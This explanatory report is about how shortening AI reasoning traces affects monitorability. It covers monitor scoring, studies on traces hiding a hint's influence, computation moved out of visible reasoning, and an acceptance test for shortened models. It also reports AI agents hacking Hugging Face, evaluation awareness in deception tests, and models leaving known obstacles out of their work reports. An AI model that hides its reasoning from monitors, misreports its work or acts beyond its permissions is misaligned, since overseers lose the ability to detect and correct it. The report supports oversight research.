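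The policy suits work that is easy to check, such as code with tests or data that must add up. Without a dependable check, the operator has to decide how much a correct answer is worth. In the example, using high effort for everything takes 75,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer, compared with about 7,700 for retries with a perfect check. High effort everywhere could still be worthwhile if a wrong answer does enough harm.

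An operator with an open-weight model could also train it to use fewer tokens on the easy queries. Before replacing the original, the operator should test the new model on the hard queries alone, with a generous token limit. Hard queries are a tenth of the total, so a 20-point loss on them would lower overall accuracy by only 2 points.

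## Checking what shorter reasoning does to safety and oversight

A model whose reasoning has been shortened can stay accurate on hard queries and still be worse to deploy, because developers read reasoning traces, usually with the help of another model, to find out what a model is doing and why. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $40 per million output tokens, so halving a 10,000-token trace saves 20 cents but also removes 5,000 tokens of possible evidence.

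In 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research led an outside analysis and wrote that a lack of reasoning traces would have greatly hindered the analysis, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

### Scoring a monitor

A monitor is a model that reads another model's trace and answers a question about its behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a coding task. A trace is monitorable if the monitor can answer such questions correctly. The usual score, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as sensitivity times specificity, is

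*g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate*

The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags cases that have the behaviour, and the true negative rate is how often it clears cases that don't. A monitor with rates of 90% and 80% scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Flagging every case scores 0, and deciding by coin toss scores 0.25 on average.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduces 13 evaluations of three kinds. In some, researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to determine whether the change influenced the answer. In others, the model solves problems with few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took. In the rest, the monitor has to detect something that researchers can verify from the output, such as cheating.

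Tests that use hints need a correction because a model sometimes gives the hinted answer even without the hint. If it gives that answer in 20% of runs without the hint and 50% with it, the hint explains only 30 of those 50 percentage points, or 60% of the hinted answers. Nobody can tell which runs those are, so the true positive rate has to be corrected for the other 40%.

### Longer traces are easier to monitor

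OpenAI found that monitors generally did better when models reasoned for longer, and far better when they could read the reasoning traces than when they saw only actions and answers. Raising the effort level on the same tasks is a fairer test of the effect of length than comparing long and short traces from different tasks. But effort can also change how often a model follows a hint or cheats, so the monitor may not be judging the same behaviour at each level.

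Model size also affects how easily a model can be monitored. OpenAI trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute. A small model at high reasoning effort could roughly match a larger one at low effort on mathematics, science and coding, and it was easier to monitor. Choosing the smaller model means using more compute or accepting slightly lower ability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once. It makes sense that larger models would be harder to monitor, though, since they can do more work per token.

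At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, wrote much shorter traces than GPT-5.6 Sol, more of its traces were empty or nearly empty, and monitors that read only the trace did worse in almost every test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the gap to short traces that omit or weaken the evidence.

OpenAI compared the two models at similar trace lengths to see whether length explained the whole gap between them. Among longer traces, the gap largely closed on three evaluations, including one with coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. It remained on two others. In one of those, a patient's opinion in the prompt influenced Astra's answers to health questions, but the traces contained what looked like independent reasons.

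Matching the lengths usually means running Astra at a higher effort level than Sol. The comparison helps explain the gap, but a customer who uses both models at medium effort still gets less revealing traces from Astra. Some of the missing information appeared in Astra's final answers, which mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. This helped monitors that read only actions and answers, but monitors that read everything generally did worse with Astra.

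### Training the same model to write less

Astra and Sol differ in many ways besides length. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared three small open-weight models with versions of the same models trained to reason more briefly. They trained separate versions of each model with L1's requested lengths, with a fixed cap, and with a reward for being shorter than other responses to the same problem. Counting L1's three lengths separately, this gave 15 comparisons.

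In one test, messages or documents revealed what a user would like to hear, and the monitor had to detect whether this had changed the model's decision. Traces shrank by up to 70%, but no score fell by more than 0.08. Even the shortest traces began with a summary of the user's profile and related the answer to the user's views.

The second test added a misleading sentence to medical exam questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a wrong answer. Most of the shortened models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. But at L1's shortest setting, 512 tokens, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2, with Qwen3-4B dropping from 0.87 to 0.62.

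Evidence of the suggestion's influence disappeared from the two models' traces in different ways. Among Qwen3-8B's responses that gave the suggested wrong answer, the share whose traces seemed to ignore the suggestion rose from 6% to 40%. Qwen3-4B's traces often still mentioned the suggestion, but as agreeing with a medical argument rather than as the reason for the answer. The share with this pattern rose from 11% to 37%.

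Token count alone did not predict these losses well. At the shortest L1 setting, Olmo 3 wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did after training with a cap, but it scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. Part of that difference may have existed before training. Across all the comparisons, the loss correlated at 0.68 with how much training had shortened a model's traces relative to their original length. A limit that is safe for one model may therefore be too low for another.

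Earlier results on length penalties are mixed. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by MacDermott and colleagues in which a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, although models learned to get around the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. They also cite Kaufmann and colleagues, who found that a length penalty reduced monitorability in toy tasks.

### Steps the model does not use

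Cutting a trace matters less if the model was not using most of it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues tested this by slightly changing the numbers in one step and measuring how far the model's confidence in its answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too, because a check may matter only when the earlier work is wrong. Their True-Thinking Score averages the two effects:

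*score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)*

Suppose that altering a check lowers confidence from 0.95 to 0.90 when the earlier work is intact, and from 0.60 to 0.10 when it is not. The check's score is 0.275, the average of the two drops, although the first drop alone would suggest that the check is almost useless.

On AIME problems, the steps of a Qwen-2.5 model scored about 0.03 on average, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3. Zhao and colleagues call the steps with little effect "decorative". Some self-checks were decorative too, with 12% of Qwen's self-checks and 21% of another model's, Nemotron, scoring below 0.005.

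These scores may understate how much of a trace matters. The researchers measured confidence right after each step, so a step that sets up an equation will score low if the model cannot yet answer with or without it. This could also be why later steps scored higher on average.

Zhao and colleagues also found a steering vector that makes a model rely on a reasoning step or disregard it. Anyone who steers a model towards brevity should test for overlap with this vector, since the steered model might still write its checks but ignore them.

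Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tried to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from unfinished reasoning traces. They used a probe on the activations, a prompt that forced an immediate answer, and a monitor that read the text so far. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test that relies mostly on recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the monitor caught up later. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved at more similar rates.

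The difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement was 0.417 for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so even on the hard GPQA-Diamond questions its text did not closely follow what the probe found. On one history question, the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the trace began, but the model still went through all four options three times.

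Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. The term may be too strong, because the monitor could give no answer while the text was inconclusive, and checking an answer can still be useful when the model already strongly favours it. The evidence that stopping early saves tokens is clearer. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of its accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved 50% of tokens and also kept 97% of accuracy.

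The two studies seem to disagree about what it means when a model reconsiders. In *Reasoning Theater*, such moments were about twice as common in traces where the probe was not highly confident throughout as in traces where it was (0.045 per step, against 0.020), and the researchers conclude that they reflect real uncertainty. But the model still sometimes reconsidered in the confident traces, and some of those moments could be the decorative checks that Zhao and colleagues found.

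### When a cut removes evidence

A reasoning step that doesn't affect the answer can still help a monitor. Suppose a trace mentions the user's politics before the model recommends a policy. Deleting that sentence might leave the recommendation unchanged, but it would remove the monitor's best clue that the model was tailoring its recommendation to the user's politics.

Conversely, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that a model doing long multiplication can use the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down, and this doesn't hinder a monitor that also knows it.

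Redundancy figures and True-Thinking Scores therefore cannot determine which steps are safe to remove. They measure how much steps affect the answer, but a step that doesn't affect the answer may still reveal the behaviour a monitor is looking for. In effect, a trace has a second minimum length, the fewest tokens a monitor needs to detect that behaviour, and this varies with the behaviour. If a model has settled on its answer before it starts to write, as DeepSeek-R1 often seemed to on MMLU-Redux, the steps it then writes contain little evidence of how it chose. Cutting those steps removes little that would help a monitor, unless one of them mentions the real reason for the answer.

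Three kinds of shortening have different effects on oversight:

| What disappears | Example | What the monitor loses | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | The model stops restating the question | Little, if the reasons remain | The steps and the monitor's score stay the same |
| Checks | The model no longer solves the problem a second way | Signs of doubt and corrected mistakes | Accuracy falls on hard questions, or repeated answers vary more |
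| Visible computation | The model reaches a result without writing out the steps | The reasoning itself | The model solves more with reasoning turned off, and the monitor misses more |

Moving computation out of the written reasoning is the easiest of these to mistake for a success, because cost falls and accuracy holds. OpenAI found that Astra could do far more without a reasoning trace than earlier models. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that models may now be able to complete tasks about ten times longer this way. Tasks that require written reasoning give some protection, but less as models learn to do more per token.

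A developer can recover some of the lost information by asking the model follow-up questions about its answer, such as whether it used a hint. OpenAI found that such questions improved monitoring, especially at low effort. Most of the gain came from the trace the model wrote before replying to them, and the reply alone helped less. These results are preliminary, but the method has the advantage of using extra tokens only on the cases someone decides to inspect.

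### Changes in the model's decisions

Shortening can also change what a model decides. Lewis-Lim and colleagues gave a second model one of the reasoning model's answers and asked it to predict the answer to a similar case, with and without the trace. They measured how much the trace helped:

*gain = (accuracy with trace − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)*

The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 comparisons, mainly because the shortened models answered less consistently when asked the same question again. No trace could make up for that inconsistency. Changes in the gain correlated at 0.87 with changes in consistency and at 0.46 with changes in length.

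Olmo 3's diabetes predictions show how large the change can be. The original model answered yes for every patient whose glucose level was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others. After L1 training, at a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91% of runs for patients in the diabetic range, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for those with normal glucose. In its traces, the model still described prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. The training data contained only competition mathematics, so a developer who tested only mathematics would have missed this.

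Shorter reasoning did not always lead to inconsistency. Under the reward for relative brevity, Qwen3-8B's traces became 65% shorter, and the gain rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. The models with shortened traces were also no more sycophantic than the originals.

Long reasoning has its own risks. In *BIASTRACE*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) studied answers to questions about people from different social groups. Some of the questions do not contain enough information to answer them. The researchers counted an answer as biased if it was wrong and matched a stereotype, and 0.72% of 125,487 answers by two Qwen3 models were biased. A judge model labelled a trace as overthinking if it showed excessive doubt, such as returning to the same options more than three times.

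With an ordinary prompt and a question that contained enough information, the odds of a biased answer were about 7.6 times as high when the trace showed overthinking. When the question lacked information, they were about 18 times as high. Traces labelled as overthinking were also longer, averaging 885 tokens against 378 for the other traces. After Ramineni and colleagues accounted for length, the odds were still about 2.5 times as high with overthinking, and longer traces were separately associated with more bias.

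A confusing question could cause both the doubt and the bias, so cutting the doubt might not remove the bias. The same study found the opposite relation between length and bias in GPT-OSS-120B, which gave more biased answers at low effort than at medium. Its traces averaged 24 tokens at low effort and 86 at medium, and at least half of the low-effort traces were empty. The model did not overthink at either level. Removing repeated doubt from a wordy model may therefore be harmless or helpful, but removing reasoning that is only a few sentences long may do harm.

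Effort can also affect the results of safety tests. When Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra, the model expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at extra-high effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. Longer traces give a model more opportunities to mention the test, so a lower rate in a model with shortened reasoning could mean that it is less aware of being tested or only that it mentions the test less often.

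Tests should also check whether models describe their completed work honestly. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the GPT-6.2 models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. OpenAI also advertises the new models as using fewer output tokens, but the two changes may be unrelated, since the versions differ in many other ways.

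### An acceptance test for a shortened model

An acceptance test should compare the original model with the shorter-reasoning version at every effort level customers can choose, using the same prompts and token limits.

1. **Accuracy by difficulty.** Sort questions by how often the original model solves them, then measure both models in new runs.
2. **Unfinished runs.** Count them as failures and also report them separately, along with the share of empty traces.
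3. **Safety behaviour.** Measure refusals of harmful and harmless requests, stereotyped errors, whether stated confidence matches accuracy, and whether reports mention known obstacles. Ask each question about ten times to measure consistency. Refusals matter here because, according to OpenAI, reasoning helps its models follow safety policies.
4. **Monitor performance.** Give the same monitor both models' traces and report both of its rates, since g-mean² alone does not show whether it misses more cases or raises more false alarms.

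Developers outside OpenAI can run much of the fourth part. Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of their datasets and the scoring code, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses them to compare Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash. For tests with hints, the released method runs each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. It uses 60% of the runs to find problems where the hint has a clear effect and the other 40% to score the monitor. Using the same runs for both would favour problems where chance made the hint seem effective. Because the hint may work on different problems for each model, the comparison should use only problems where it has a clear effect on both models.

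OpenAI does not report a result if fewer than 10% of problems show an effect or, in tests of outcomes such as cheating, if there are fewer than three positive cases. An acceptance test needs far more than three positive cases, because with three the measured true positive rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. If the rate is near 85%, estimating the difference between two models to within five percentage points takes about 400 independent positive cases from each. If accuracy is near 50%, estimating a difference in accuracy to within three points takes about 2,100 independent runs of each model. Someone should also read a sample of the monitor's mistakes. When OpenAI did this for one of its evaluations, most of the misses were disagreements between the monitor and the grader rather than hidden reasoning.

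The limits should be set before the test. In this invented example, each cell gives the original model's result and then the shortened model's:

| Measure | Limit | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trace, in tokens | – | 900, 400 | 4,000, 1,800 | 12,000, 6,000 |
| Accuracy on easy questions | 1-point fall | 97%, 97% | 98%, 98% | 98%, 98% |
| Accuracy on hard questions | 3-point fall | 41%, 40% | 58%, 57% | 70%, 61% |
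| Unfinished runs | 1-point rise | 0%, 0% | 1%, 1% | 4%, 2% |
| Harmful requests refused | 1-point fall | 98%, 98% | 99%, 99% | 99%, 99% |
| Monitor's true positive rate | 5-point fall | 70%, 48% | 84%, 82% | 90%, 88% |
| Monitor's true negative rate | 5-point fall | 92%, 93% | 93%, 92% | 94%, 94% |
| Decision | | Reject | Accept | Reject |

At low effort, the shortened model is almost as accurate as the original, but the monitor misses many more cases and its g-mean² falls from 0.64 to 0.45. At high effort, the monitor still works, but the model has lost reasoning it needed for hard questions. A developer who tested only medium effort would miss both problems. The operator could use the shortened model at medium effort and keep the original for low and high effort.
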